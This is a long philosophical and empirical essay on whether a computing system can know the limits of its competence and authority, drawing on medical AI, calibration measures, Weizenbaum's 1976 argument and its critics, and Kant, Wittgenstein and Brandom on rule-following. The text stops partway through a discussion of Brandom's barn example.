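# Can a Computing System Know Its Own Limits, or Must That Knowledge Come from Social Life?

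## What it means to know one's own limits

Knowing one's own limits means being able to tell which tasks one does reliably and which one does not, and turning to someone else for the rest. Psychologists study this as part of metacognition, which is how people monitor their own knowledge and reasoning and use what they find. For engineers the problem is practical, because when a program's wrong answers look exactly like its right ones, users have to find the errors themselves. Whether a computing system could have this knowledge at all is an older and more philosophical question. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that human judgement rests on a socialisation no machine can share, and sensing that a task is beyond one's ability seems to be a large part of judgement.

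The phrase "knowing one's own limits" covers several abilities, and a person or a program could have some without the others. An ordinary hospital at night is enough to show how they differ.

### A doctor and a scan reader on the same night

Suppose a junior doctor is covering the wards alone at three in the morning. In *Learning Out of Hours*, a review of research on such shifts, Thomas (2026) describes the usual conditions as fewer staff, senior doctors out of sight, unfamiliar patients and several requests at once. Suppose the hospital also has a program that reads chest X-rays and gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for each of several findings, including a collapsed lung.

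Sometimes the doctor will be unsure of a particular answer. Suppose an X-ray shows a faint line near the edge of the lung, and she thinks it is about equally likely to be a small collapse or only a fold of skin. The program can do something at least outwardly similar by returning 0.5.

Knowing which kinds of case one handles badly is different, because it concerns a whole class of cases and can matter even when no single case feels doubtful. The doctor may feel sure about a child's X-ray and still discount that feeling because she has read very few of them. She is drawing on knowledge of her competence boundary, the line between the tasks she does reliably and those she does not. The program has such a boundary too, but a score of 0.97 on a child's image does not indicate which side of it the image lies on. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting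 of AI medical imaging* has an appendix on misdiagnosis in children when AI ran outside its intended use. The boundary can also depend on differences less visible than age. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out that a model trained on one specialist centre's images may fail in a community hospital because the scanners, contrast agents and patients differ.

A doctor may also suspect that something she has not thought of is in play. This is harder to pin down, since she cannot name what she is missing. General practitioners recognise the experience. In *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice*, Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues (2009) had 27 Dutch and Belgian doctors rate and criticise definitions of it over four rounds. The doctors settled on a "sense of alarm", meaning unease about a possible bad outcome when specific indications are lacking, which prompts the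 doctor to look for hypotheses. A meta-analysis, *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, found that the odds of cancer were about four times higher when the doctor had a gut feeling (odds ratio 4.24, with a wide interval from 2.26 to 7.94). But most of those feelings came with symptoms, and cancer is a disease doctors already know, so the figure is only indirect evidence that they can sense what they have not thought of.

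A program can have something comparable. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* describes a neural network that outlines organs on scans of prostate cancer patients. The researchers used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same scan through the network many times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and measured how much the runs disagreed. The average disagreement separated every unfamiliar scan from every familiar one. That is an impressive result, but it comes from one study and one set of unfamiliar scans, and the method might miss scans that are unusual in some other way. The score also shows only that a scan is unlike the training images. The doctor's unease leads her to look for what she has missed, but the program's score has no effect unless somebody has set it to trigger an alarm.

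A doctor's unease helps the patient only if the doctor acts on it. The General Medical Council's *Good medical practice*, the rulebook for doctors in the United Kingdom, tells them to "recognise and work within" the limits of their competence, so recognising a limit is not enough. Thomas cites a study of 50 junior doctors in which 36% worried about waking senior colleagues at night and 12% admitted to holding back from a call for fear of criticism or conflict. Those who held back may have known that they were in difficulty. (How sure one should be before calling depends on how disruptive the call would be and how much harm an error would do, and there are exact rules for this trade-off.) The right person to ask isn't always more senior. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a world-class cardiologist who judges that a junior colleague is better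 placed on a case because he knows the patient's history better than she does, and so consults him.

Software often has no way to report uncertainty. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) quotes a radiologist in Liège who said that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". The complaint is about behaviour, because a program could compute a score of 0.5 internally and still display a finding if its designers gave it no option to abstain (decline to answer) or defer (pass the case to someone else).

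Finally, some decisions belong to someone else. A patient who understands the choice can refuse an operation, even if the doctor is certain it would help and is right. The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* states that nobody else can decide for an adult who has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question. This is a limit of authority, and it applies however capable someone is. Colleagues set such limits too. *Deus Ex Machina*, an ethnography of respiratory care, describes a night registrar, a doctor still in specialist training, who started a gravely ill woman on breathing support through a mask after the consultant in charge had ruled it out. The registrar was alone, and the family was pressing for treatment. The following night the registrar increased the mask's air pressure, despite knowing the plan. The registrar exceeded the limits of their authority,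 whether or not the treatment was also a clinical mistake.

The law sets the limits for software that reads medical scans. UK *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* allows software to support the evaluation of a scan but not to work autonomously. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* adds that only trained human operators can be responsible for the result. Oxipit, a software vendor, reports in *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) that one product has European certification to report certain normal chest X-rays on its own, but that UK rules do not allow this without conditions such as a radiologist's signature. The software reads the images equally well in both places, but its authority differs, and it could not learn this from the images, however closely it examined them.

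### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers have precise measures for the simplest of these abilities, being more or less sure of an answer. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, someone who reports 75% confidence in each of many answers is perfectly calibrated if 75% of them are right (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how much higher confidence is for right answers than for wrong ones.

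A program that reads 100 scans, gets 70 right and gives each answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated. But a radiologist with time to recheck 40 of the scans can't use those scores to choose which ones, and will catch on average 12 of the 30 errors. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) makes the same point with a model that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. The table compares this program, labeled A, with two other hypothetical programs of equal accuracy.

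| Program | Stated confidence | Right answers | Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one | Errors among the 40 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 scans | 70 | 0.50 | about 12 of 30 |
| B | 90% on 60 scans, 40% on the other 40 | 54 and 16 | 0.79 | 24 of 30 |
| C | 99% on 70 scans, 95% on the other 30 | 70 and 0 | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |

The fourth column is the standard measure of discrimination, the type-2 AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. This is close to program B's value, although GPT-3.5 was also overconfident.

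Program C is wrong every time it reports 95%, but a user who notices the pattern can correct for it by reading 99 as "right" and 95 as "wrong". Nobody can correct program A this way, because it always reports the same number. Discrimination is therefore the more basic property for deciding when to ask for help. The doctor who knows only that she gets seven cases in ten right has learned something true about herself, but she can't use it to decide which patient to call about.

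Comparing a person with a program is complicated because discrimination depends partly on skill at the task itself, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains. A higher AUROC may therefore reflect better scan reading rather than better self-monitoring. Psychologists correct for this with the ratio meta-d'/d'. Here d' measures how well someone tells, say, a collapsed lung from a healthy one, and meta-d' is the value of d' that would account for the pattern of their confidence. A ratio of 1 means that their confidence reflects all the information that went into the answer. None of these figures measures whether someone recognizes the limits of their authority, so a doctor could score perfectly on all of them and still overrule her patients.

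### Three claims about where the knowledge comes from

The formal claim is that a fully specified procedure can produce knowledge of one's own limits, so a machine could have that knowledge without an upbringing or colleagues. The radiotherapy network is a small piece of evidence for this claim. One program's failure is weak evidence against it, because another program might succeed. A proof that no procedure can do some part of the task would be strong evidence against it, provided the proof did not also apply to people. So would a kind of limit that people keep recognising but no procedure detects from the same information.

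The developmental social claim is a causal one, that people learn from other people where their competence ends. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) give its main statement in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, and they limit it to explicit metacognition, the conscious kind that people can report and reason with. They argue that children learn from others to tell a feeling of doubt from a feeling of fear, to work out what the doubt means, and to express it so that others can use it. They accept that infants may inherit a core capacity for monitoring that works without conscious reflection. Johnson and colleagues suspect instead that human metacognition is mainly an evolved adaptation, though they offer this as a starting point and do not argue for it at length.

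Heyes and colleagues also list tests that could count against their claim. If social learning shapes discrimination, it should vary between cultures, and people who are good at it should pass it on to those they work with. When they wrote, nobody had used twins to measure how heritable discrimination is. High heritability would weaken the claim, but less than one might expect, because genes could act by making some children more attentive to their teachers. Finding full explicit metacognition in someone whom nobody had taught or corrected would weaken it far more.

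The stronger, constitutive social claim is that knowing one's limits consists partly in standing in social relations, so nothing outside those relations could have this knowledge. This is most plausible for limits of authority. Without a consultant, a hospital and a patient, the registrar would have had no limit to cross or know about. The claim can also be extended to competence. Radiologists decide what counts as a correct reading, so even the program's error rate depends on their standards. But a biopsy can show a tumour that every radiologist missed, which suggests that the standards are not entirely social.

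Few sources defend the claim outright. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, comes near it when he describes explicit metacognition as what lets us reflect on our behaviour and justify it to others. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, hold that one form of metacognition exists for control across several people. Both views concern what metacognition is for, and something can serve a social purpose without being social in nature.

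The natural counterexample is a system that is accountable to nobody yet abstains exactly where it would have gone wrong, in new cases as well as old ones. A defender of the claim can reply that this is only reliable behaviour, not knowledge. But they then need to explain what is missing and what difference it would make to the patient. Without that explanation, no evidence could count for or against the claim.

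The formal and developmental claims can both be true, because how one kind of being acquires a capacity does not settle what else could have it. People learn long division from teachers, for example, but a calculator does it without being taught. The constitutive claim conflicts with the formal one because it implies that an isolated machine cannot know its own limits. But a program with a recognised place among people who correct it and take responsibility for it might have the social relations that the constitutive claim requires.

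### What a language model is

Much of the current argument concerns language models rather than programs like the scan reader. A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that might come next in a text. To write an answer, it selects one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete, as Johnson and colleagues describe. If the answer includes "I am 70% sure", the same process produced those words. Researchers can therefore measure a model's confidence from its words or from the token probabilities, and Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities are usually better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Neither measure necessarily reflects the model's own limits in particular. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models for yes-or-no judgements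 of whether they could solve given problems. On factual questions, the judgements largely followed a shared estimate of which questions are hard, and one model's judgements matched another model's performance about as well as its own.

Developers begin training with a network whose billions of adjustable numbers are set at random. They have it predict each next token in passages from an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. Training penalises confident misses much more heavily than hedged ones, so this stage favours probabilities that match real frequencies, which is a sort of calibration. The model also learns human expressions of doubt from the text, but these reflect what the writers did not know, which may differ from what the model does not know.

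The next stage of training uses feedback. In the best-known method, people choose which of two answers from the model they prefer, a second program called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and code, developers can often check the result automatically instead. Human feedback is the part of training that most resembles socialisation, since other people correct the model, though nobody holds it to account afterwards. It has not reliably taught models their limits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on human feedback worsened the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4, possibly because reward models tend to favour confident answers. Steyvers and Peters trace the same bias to the human judges, who mark down responses that express uncertainty. However, *Metacognition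 in LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that models express their uncertainty more faithfully when developers also reward them for judging their own accuracy well.

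## Weizenbaum's argument about judgement and socialisation

Joseph Weizenbaum began to worry about what people would hand over to computers after he watched them use ELIZA, a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. ELIZA printed a reply in English to whatever a user typed. Many people call it the first chatbot, but Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and on the processes of interpretation and misinterpretation.

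ELIZA was a pattern-matching program that looked up each word of the user's sentence in a list of keywords and used rules attached to those keywords to turn the sentence into a reply. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) cites Weizenbaum's example of the word "everybody". People who say it often mean somebody in particular, so Weizenbaum ranked it above "I", which let the program ask whom the user had in mind. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum picked this setting because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. This hid the program's lack of knowledge from its users. If a patient mentions a quarrel with her sister and the therapist says "Tell me about your sister", nobody concludes that the therapist has never heard of sisters.

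Weizenbaum was uncomfortable with how well ELIZA's replies concealed its lack of understanding. In the best-known incident, retold in The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, his secretary, who had seen him create the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) adds that some people hailed ELIZA as the beginning of electronic psychotherapy for patients who could not get a human therapist. Others took it for a general solution to getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum had argued that no general solution was possible, because everyday talk depends so heavily on its context.

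Weizenbaum (1972) wrote in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* that most of the harm computers could do depended much more on the properties people attribute to them than on what the machines can or can't actually do. He therefore held that computer scientists had a duty to make the fallibility and limitations of their systems "brilliantly clear". As an example of the damage an error could do, he cited a programming mistake that had destroyed 117 weather balloons at once the year before. He also contrasted Dendral, a chemistry program based on an explicit theory that a user could examine and dispute, with many military and management systems, which teams had patched together over years and no single person understood any longer. As a result, he argued, nobody was responsible for "what the machine says". Weizenbaum assumed throughout that people would have to know a system's limits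 and tell other people about them, and he did not consider a system that reported its own limits.

### Judging and calculating, choosing and deciding

*Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976) grew out of these worries. Calculation here means following what mathematicians call an effective procedure, a set of rules that fixes every step. Angus explains that such rules must contain all the necessary information, because a computer can't fall back on a context that everyone takes for granted. Judgement, the capacity to choose well in human affairs, draws on that kind of context.

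Weizenbaum applied the contrast between judgement and calculation to people as well as machines. Berry traces it to the political theorist Hannah Arendt, whom Weizenbaum quotes on page 14. Arendt wrote that the people who made and executed policy prided themselves on being rational, and that they "did not judge; they calculated". She criticised them for calculating where they should have judged, and Weizenbaum feared that computers would encourage more of this.

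The second distinction comes on page 259, where Weizenbaum writes that instrumental reason can make decisions, "but there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". Instrumental reason takes a goal as given and works out how to reach it. The most natural reading is that deciding is selecting a means to a given end, while choosing includes settling which ends are worth having. Suppose a hospital has one scanner and thirty patients waiting. A program can decide who goes first if somebody has told it to rank patients by medical urgency. But it takes a choice, in this sense, to settle whether urgency should always outrank other considerations, such as how many weeks a patient has already spent in pain.

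Angus admired the book but complained that Weizenbaum never explains what judgement is. Weizenbaum dwells on calculation and its defects more than on the judgement that is supposed to do better. This gap is serious because nobody can test whether a machine lacks judgement without some idea of what judgement involves. Angus also saw a difficulty in tying judgement so closely to context. If people can think only within the contexts in which their thinking developed, they can't criticise those contexts or notice when a new situation calls for something else. But to know her limits, a person has to recognise when a case lies outside what her upbringing or training prepared her for.

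### The argument in numbered steps

A compact statement of the argument appears in a letter of 16 April 1976 to John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford who had written a hostile review of the book. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, quoted his own pages to correct McCarthy's account of them. With a few lines from elsewhere in the book, and with the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

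1. There is no evident bound on the intelligence that a computer could in principle attain (p. 210).
2. How well someone understands human affairs depends on their socialisation.
3. A computer's socialisation must necessarily differ from a human being's.
4. So a computer's intelligence, however great, must always be alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs (p. 213).
5. Some tasks in that range, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, demand wisdom that an alien intelligence lacks.
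6. People ought not to give a task that demands wisdom to something that lacks it.
7. So people ought not to give those tasks to computers (p. 227).

McCarthy took one of the main points of Weizenbaum's book to be that computers can't reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum replied that he had nowhere limited their reasoning power. His argument starts from this concession, so his objection would apply even to a computer cleverer than any human judge. He thought such a machine would still lack something that people acquire by living among people.

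The argument depends most on its third step, which Weizenbaum supports least. In the book he calls the difference between human and machine socialisation so obvious that asking about it seems ludicrous. In the letter he defines socialisation only as acquiring knowledge from experience with the world. A computer's experience differs from a person's, but one person's experience also differs from another's, and he needs to explain why this particular difference leaves a gap that no amount of intelligence can close.

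The fourth step has a stronger and a weaker form. Today in Science History's *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes* gives the book's stronger wording, that computers' intelligence must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", with no limit on which ones. (It cites page 223 for the passage, while Weizenbaum's letter cites page 213.) In the letter, Weizenbaum limits the claim to "a certain range of human affairs". This weaker form is easier to defend, but it doesn't specify how wide the range is or who could tell when a question falls inside it.

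### "Cannot" and "ought not"

Up to the fourth step, the argument concerns what computers cannot be, but its conclusion is about what people ought not to do with them. Weizenbaum insisted that this conclusion did not depend on computers performing badly. On page 227, in a passage Angus quotes, he says that the relevant issues are ethical and that questions beginning with "can" will not settle them. On the same page, as quoted by Berry, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, some of which may even be correct. He objects that computers would make them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

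A perfectly accurate computer judge would therefore not have satisfied Weizenbaum, and presumably neither would one that was right in most cases and passed every doubtful one to a human colleague. His objection was not that computers would make mistakes.

One version of Weizenbaum's "ought not" could be temporary. In the best-known sentence on page 227, he argues only that we "ought not now" to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody can make them wise at present. Read by itself, this allows for a wise computer later. His remark about unacceptable bases rules that out, because he adds that computers would "always and necessarily" decide on them. Only this permanent version needs the claim that computers must remain alien.

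McCarthy charged Weizenbaum with saying that researchers should give up on a problem in artificial intelligence if it remains unsolved after twenty years. Weizenbaum replied by quoting page 198 of his book, where he warns that it would be wrong to base impossibility arguments about computers entirely on our present ignorance. McCarthy answered that the book couples many of its assertions with counter-assertions, an inconsistency he considered a major fault. His charge seems unfair on this point. Weizenbaum's claim that computers must stay alien may be wrong, but he based it on a supposed difference in how people and machines acquire knowledge, and much better programs in 1976 would not have affected it. His warning does apply to anyone who concludes from a chatbot's confident wrong answer that no machine could ever know better.

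### Would an alien intelligence know where its competence ends?

Weizenbaum was writing about judgement in human affairs, and he was not writing about calibration. None of the steps above concerns whether a program's confidence could match its accuracy, or whether it could abstain on the questions it would get wrong. To conclude from his argument that a machine cannot know where its competence ends, one needs a further premise, roughly this: *whoever lacks the understanding that a range of affairs demands cannot tell when a case falls within that range.*

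A person doesn't always need to have been raised in a society to recognise the limits of her competence there. Suppose a Norwegian engineer has just moved to a village in Ghana, and a neighbour dies. She doesn't know what to wear to the funeral, whether to bring money or food, or how long to stay. But she knows that she doesn't know, so she asks the family next door. Her intelligence is alien to this range of human affairs in something like Weizenbaum's sense, since she was brought up differently and cleverness alone won't supply what she missed. To recognise her ignorance, she only needs to know that funerals differ from place to place, which she could have read in a guidebook.

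The premise is more plausible when nothing prompts her to ask. Suppose she hands over her gift with her left hand, which many Ghanaians consider rude. In Norway either hand is fine, so she feels no doubt and doesn't think to ask anyone. This is unawareness, and local understanding would have protected her from it. A weaker premise therefore seems right, that an outsider will miss some limits an insider would notice. But that is a difference of degree and doesn't justify "cannot". She can also reduce the damage by asking her neighbours to tell her when she does something wrong, even though she doesn't know in advance what it will be.

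A defender of Weizenbaum might say that the engineer is less of an outsider than a computer would be. She learned what a custom is and how it feels to give offence in the society where she grew up, so she arrives in Ghana already knowing what sort of thing she might be missing. A computer has had no such upbringing. This is probably the best reply in the spirit of the book, but it changes the argument. In his third step, Weizenbaum says that a computer's socialisation is different, but the engineer's is different too. The reply depends on the claim that a computer has no real socialisation, which he did not argue for.

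Another defence starts from the difference between following a rule and knowing when it applies. Angus gives the example of a teacher who says that you can't add apples and oranges. You can if you count them as pieces of fruit, but you can't tell from arithmetic alone which description suits the purpose. Similarly, a program could follow its procedure faultlessly in a case the procedure doesn't fit. The hospital's scanner program might one day have to rank two patients whose claims depend on something other than urgency, and it would produce a ranking as usual. The data might not show that a sorting problem had become a question of fairness. Designers can add a second procedure that checks whether the first one applies, as the researchers did with the radiotherapy network, but that check might find nothing unusual about two patients with ordinary records. The later philosophical arguments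 about socialisation address whether people escape this difficulty.

Weizenbaum's conclusion fits limits of authority better than limits of competence. If a computer ought not to sentence people even when its sentences would be correct, then examining its own error rate will never reveal that limit, and somebody has to specify it. A machine can follow the instruction "pass all sentencing to a judge" without the wisdom that sentencing demands, just as the engineer can learn that she has no vote in the village council without understanding its politics.

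### McCarthy and the deaf-blind

McCarthy, who also worked on formal ways of reasoning about ignorance, replied within two days. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he said he understood the argument that computers can't understand humans because their experience differs, but disagreed with it. His counterexample was that people who are deaf, mute and blind overcome these handicaps and develop "world-views surprisingly similar to those of people without those handicaps".

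This is a good objection to the argument as the letter states it. If socialisation is just learning from experience with the world, then people who have never seen or heard anything have been socialised very differently from everyone else. Their understanding should then be alien over a wide range of human affairs, but it isn't. So a difference in experience does not by itself make an intelligence alien, and Weizenbaum needed to explain which differences do.

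One possible answer is that deaf-blind people were also raised and taught by others. McCarthy names nobody, but in the most famous case, a teacher spelled words into Helen Keller's hand until she grasped that they named things. Keller also had a human body that felt hunger, cold and pain. McCarthy's example is therefore decent evidence that sight and hearing are dispensable, but it provides very little evidence about a mind that had neither an upbringing nor a human body.

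The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had already stated a version of the argument that the counterexample does not refute. In a review that he sent to McCarthy in March, Lederberg (1976) dismissed much of the book's case against machine imagination as assertions of personal faith, but he found one "persuasive kernel". He wrote that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, "in a word, of having shared love". A deaf-blind child can have that experience. Weizenbaum made a similar point at a panel in Davos in 2008, two months before he died, when he said of an artificial companion, "She was never a child", according to the New Republic.

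The drawback of this defence is that it replaces the letter's broad definition of socialisation with a narrower one, which requires being brought up by other people. Whether machines must lack such an upbringing depends partly on how people treat them. Lederberg said only that it was "unlikely and undesirable" for machines to receive one, not that it was impossible.

The example also bears on knowing one's limits, though McCarthy did not use it that way. Someone blind from birth knows that she can't judge whether a jacket matches a skirt, so she asks a friend who can see. She has no experience of colour, yet she can say quite precisely where her competence stops. That counts against the further premise about alien intelligence. But she knows this limit because sighted people told her about colour and corrected her when she got it wrong, as the developmental social claim would predict.

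McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed less about what to do in practice than their tone suggests. McCarthy supported no existing program as a therapist and thought work on one premature until researchers understood mental processes better. He would have judged a later candidate as doctors judge a new treatment, by testing its efficacy and side effects. Weizenbaum doubted that a machine could cure anybody in a full sense, because he feared that its patients would come to see themselves as objects. McCarthy could count that as a side effect and look for it in a trial. If the trial didn't find it, Weizenbaum would have lost one of his reasons. But he also feared for the wider culture's image of what it is to be human, which no trial on patients would measure.

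### Kuipers and Buchanan

Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, accepted more of the argument than McCarthy did but drew a different conclusion. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, agreed that an "enormous cultural gulf" would inevitably separate an intelligent computer from human beings. He pointed out that social scientists can say a good deal about how much common culture a psychiatrist or a judge must share with the people they deal with. He thought a computer would be unsuitable for these roles, but called this a technical judgement, not a moral one.

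If a role demands a certain amount of shared culture, Weizenbaum's "ought not" becomes a question of competence again. The limit is also easier to know, because people can ask how much of that culture a given machine has, and a sufficiently intelligent machine could ask the same about itself and decline the work. But the objection then weakens as machines come to share more human culture, which Weizenbaum would not have accepted. Kuipers treated responsibility separately. He wrote that a human is responsible for whatever a machine does, at least until people have worked out what it could mean for a computer to take responsibility.

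In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Bruce Buchanan (1976), one of the developers of Dendral, reduced the book to three propositions: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of experience that no language can describe; and it is therefore wrong to have computers deal with human affairs. The second proposition differs from the argument in Weizenbaum's letter because it rests on what language can't express and leaves out socialisation. Buchanan mainly doubted the first, the moral premise. He observed that we sometimes want to be treated as less than whole persons. For example, a fair vote count treats every voter as anonymous.

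The same doubt applies to judgement. In some tasks, attention to the whole person causes error or favouritism, and a patient might prefer a scan reader that knows nothing about her except the scan. So not everything that affects people demands wisdom. Buchanan added that Weizenbaum's view, pushed far enough, makes even the worst human decision-makers better qualified than the best possible program. He found it more credible that programs are dangerous mainly when poor managers use them. A competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them.

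Buchanan also asked how a program could convey its scope and limitations to the manager who uses it, and so came closer than anyone else in the 1976 exchange to asking whether a machine could know its own limits. He shifts part of the duty that Weizenbaum had given to computer scientists four years earlier onto the program, which should be able to show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. The program doesn't have to be wise to do this. One that could report "these rules cover only adults" would help a doctor even if it had no idea what childhood is like. It would help less with a limit that its designers had never thought of. Lederberg's advice is useful for such limits, since he suggested that people treat a complex program as an experiment and trust it only as far as experience has borne it out.

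### Weizenbaum after ChatGPT

In a 2023 essay, Berry rereads Weizenbaum's book in light of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched the year before. He thinks the book's warnings have come true. Users still attribute more understanding to a machine than it has, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect, and the chat window still hides what produces the words. In ChatGPT's case, what it hides includes the writing of many people who did not know their work would be used this way. These are good reasons to distrust a fluent answer, including a fluent admission of doubt.

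Berry is less useful on socialisation, where language models differ most from ELIZA. Weizenbaum wrote all of DOCTOR's rules himself, whereas a language model is trained on human writing and human feedback. On the letter's broad definition, this training is a kind of socialisation, and it overlaps with ours far more than anything Weizenbaum had seen. It still isn't an upbringing, so the third step of his argument stands. But it is now harder to say how wide a range of human affairs the remaining difference puts beyond a model's reach.

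In a closing note, Berry defines the uncomputable as the problems that society considers inappropriate for computation, setting aside the technical sense of what an algorithm can represent. This matches Weizenbaum's "ought not". It also means the boundary can move without any change in the machine, for instance when a legislature allows software to settle small claims or forbids it to grant bail. A system that had learned the old boundary perfectly would then be wrong about it until somebody updated the system.

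## Philosophical arguments for and against a social basis of judgement

A procedure that checks whether the scanner program's ranking rule suits a case may itself be unsuited to some cases, so the designers might want a second procedure to check the first. Immanuel Kant described this difficulty in human judgement in 1781.

### Kant's regress

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant defined judgement as the capacity to subsume under rules, or "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). Suppose a hospital tells its junior doctors to call the consultant whenever a patient is deteriorating. To follow this rule, a doctor has to judge whether her patient is deteriorating. The hospital could add a second rule, such as "call if the upper blood pressure reading falls below 90". She would then have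 to judge whether a reading of 88 counts, because the cuff may be loose, or the patient may be a small, healthy woman whose pressure is always 88. Applying a further rule about cuffs and small patients would also take judgement.

Kant concluded that a person must at some point apply a rule without another rule for how to apply it. He considered judgement a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from rules. He observed that a physician may know many good rules and still misapply them, either because he lacks natural judgement or because he has had too little practice with examples and real cases. "Ask for help when the case is beyond you" is also a rule, so the same regress applies to knowing one's limits.

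The British mathematician Alan Turing answered a similar argument, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. Some people infer that human beings can't be machines because no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every conceivable situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. Turing replied by distinguishing rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A person can have a rule of conduct in mind and act on it, such as "Stop at red lights", whereas a law of behaviour, such as that a man squeaks when you pinch him, holds whether or not he has ever heard of it. A machine only has to obey laws of behaviour, and people may obey them too, even though they have no complete set of rules of conduct. Turing added that such laws can be very hard to discover by observation. He had written a small program that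 answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

Turing's distinction stops the regress of rules for interpreting rules. The regress arises only for something that has to interpret its rules, and a processor doesn't, because its circuits pass from one state to the next without judging whether an instruction applies.

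Kant's argument has more force against rule-based programs than against neural networks. In the 1980s, developers built such programs by interviewing human experts and writing their rules as code. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, criticises these programs for describing a social practice from the outside. They could not identify, for instance, when an expert would legitimately break a rule. A neural network has no such rulebook. Training on examples gives it tendencies to respond in certain ways, which is somewhat similar to what Kant thought examples did for a physician.

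The network's arithmetic could be called a rulebook. Each multiplication follows a fixed rule, so the network does calculate in Weizenbaum's sense. But those rules are about numbers, and none of them refers to a deteriorating patient. If the doctor's brain obeys the laws of physics, it also follows rules that don't refer to patients, so the regress doesn't separate people from machines.

The reply has a weakness, because a disposition is only what something tends to do. If a network tends to label a faint line as a collapsed lung, nothing in that tendency makes the label right or wrong. But a system can't know where it goes wrong unless it can be wrong.

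### Wittgenstein and Brandom on getting it right

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known discussion of this problem. A teacher trains a pupil to write out a series by adding 2 each time. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. Every example he had seen fits "add 2 up to 1000 and then add 4", and he could misunderstand any further explanation in a similar way. His own inclination can't show him the mistake, since he was inclined to write 1004. Wittgenstein concluded that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it, and that nobody can follow a rule "privately", because whatever seemed right to that person would then be right, and the word "right" would mean nothing.

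Many readers, influenced by a 1982 book by the philosopher Saul Kripke, think the community supplies the missing standard. On this reading, the pupil is wrong because the rest of us write 1002 and he does not. Knowing where one's competence ends would then depend on other people, because they determine what counts as a mistake.

The argument does expose a weakness in some methods of self-checking. Wittgenstein compared checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Johnson and colleagues list a technique called self-consistency, in which a language model works through several chains of reasoning for the same question and compares their conclusions. This is more useful than buying a second copy of the paper, because the chains can disagree, which shows that at least one contains an error. But if the model has learned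 something false, every chain may repeat it.

The philosopher Robert Brandom gives an argument that bears more directly on competence. It starts from a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and says, "That's a barn." He is right, but the district is full of barn facades that look real from the road, and he happens to have looked at the only genuine barn. Most people hesitate to say that he knows it is a barn, because he would have said the same of any facade.

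In an essay called *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom asks what happens if we look further than the district. Suppose the barns and facades are distributed like this, with each area including the one above it:

| Area | Real barns | Facades | Share of "That's a barn" that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry's county | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| His state | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |
| His country | 5,000 | 45,000 | 10% |

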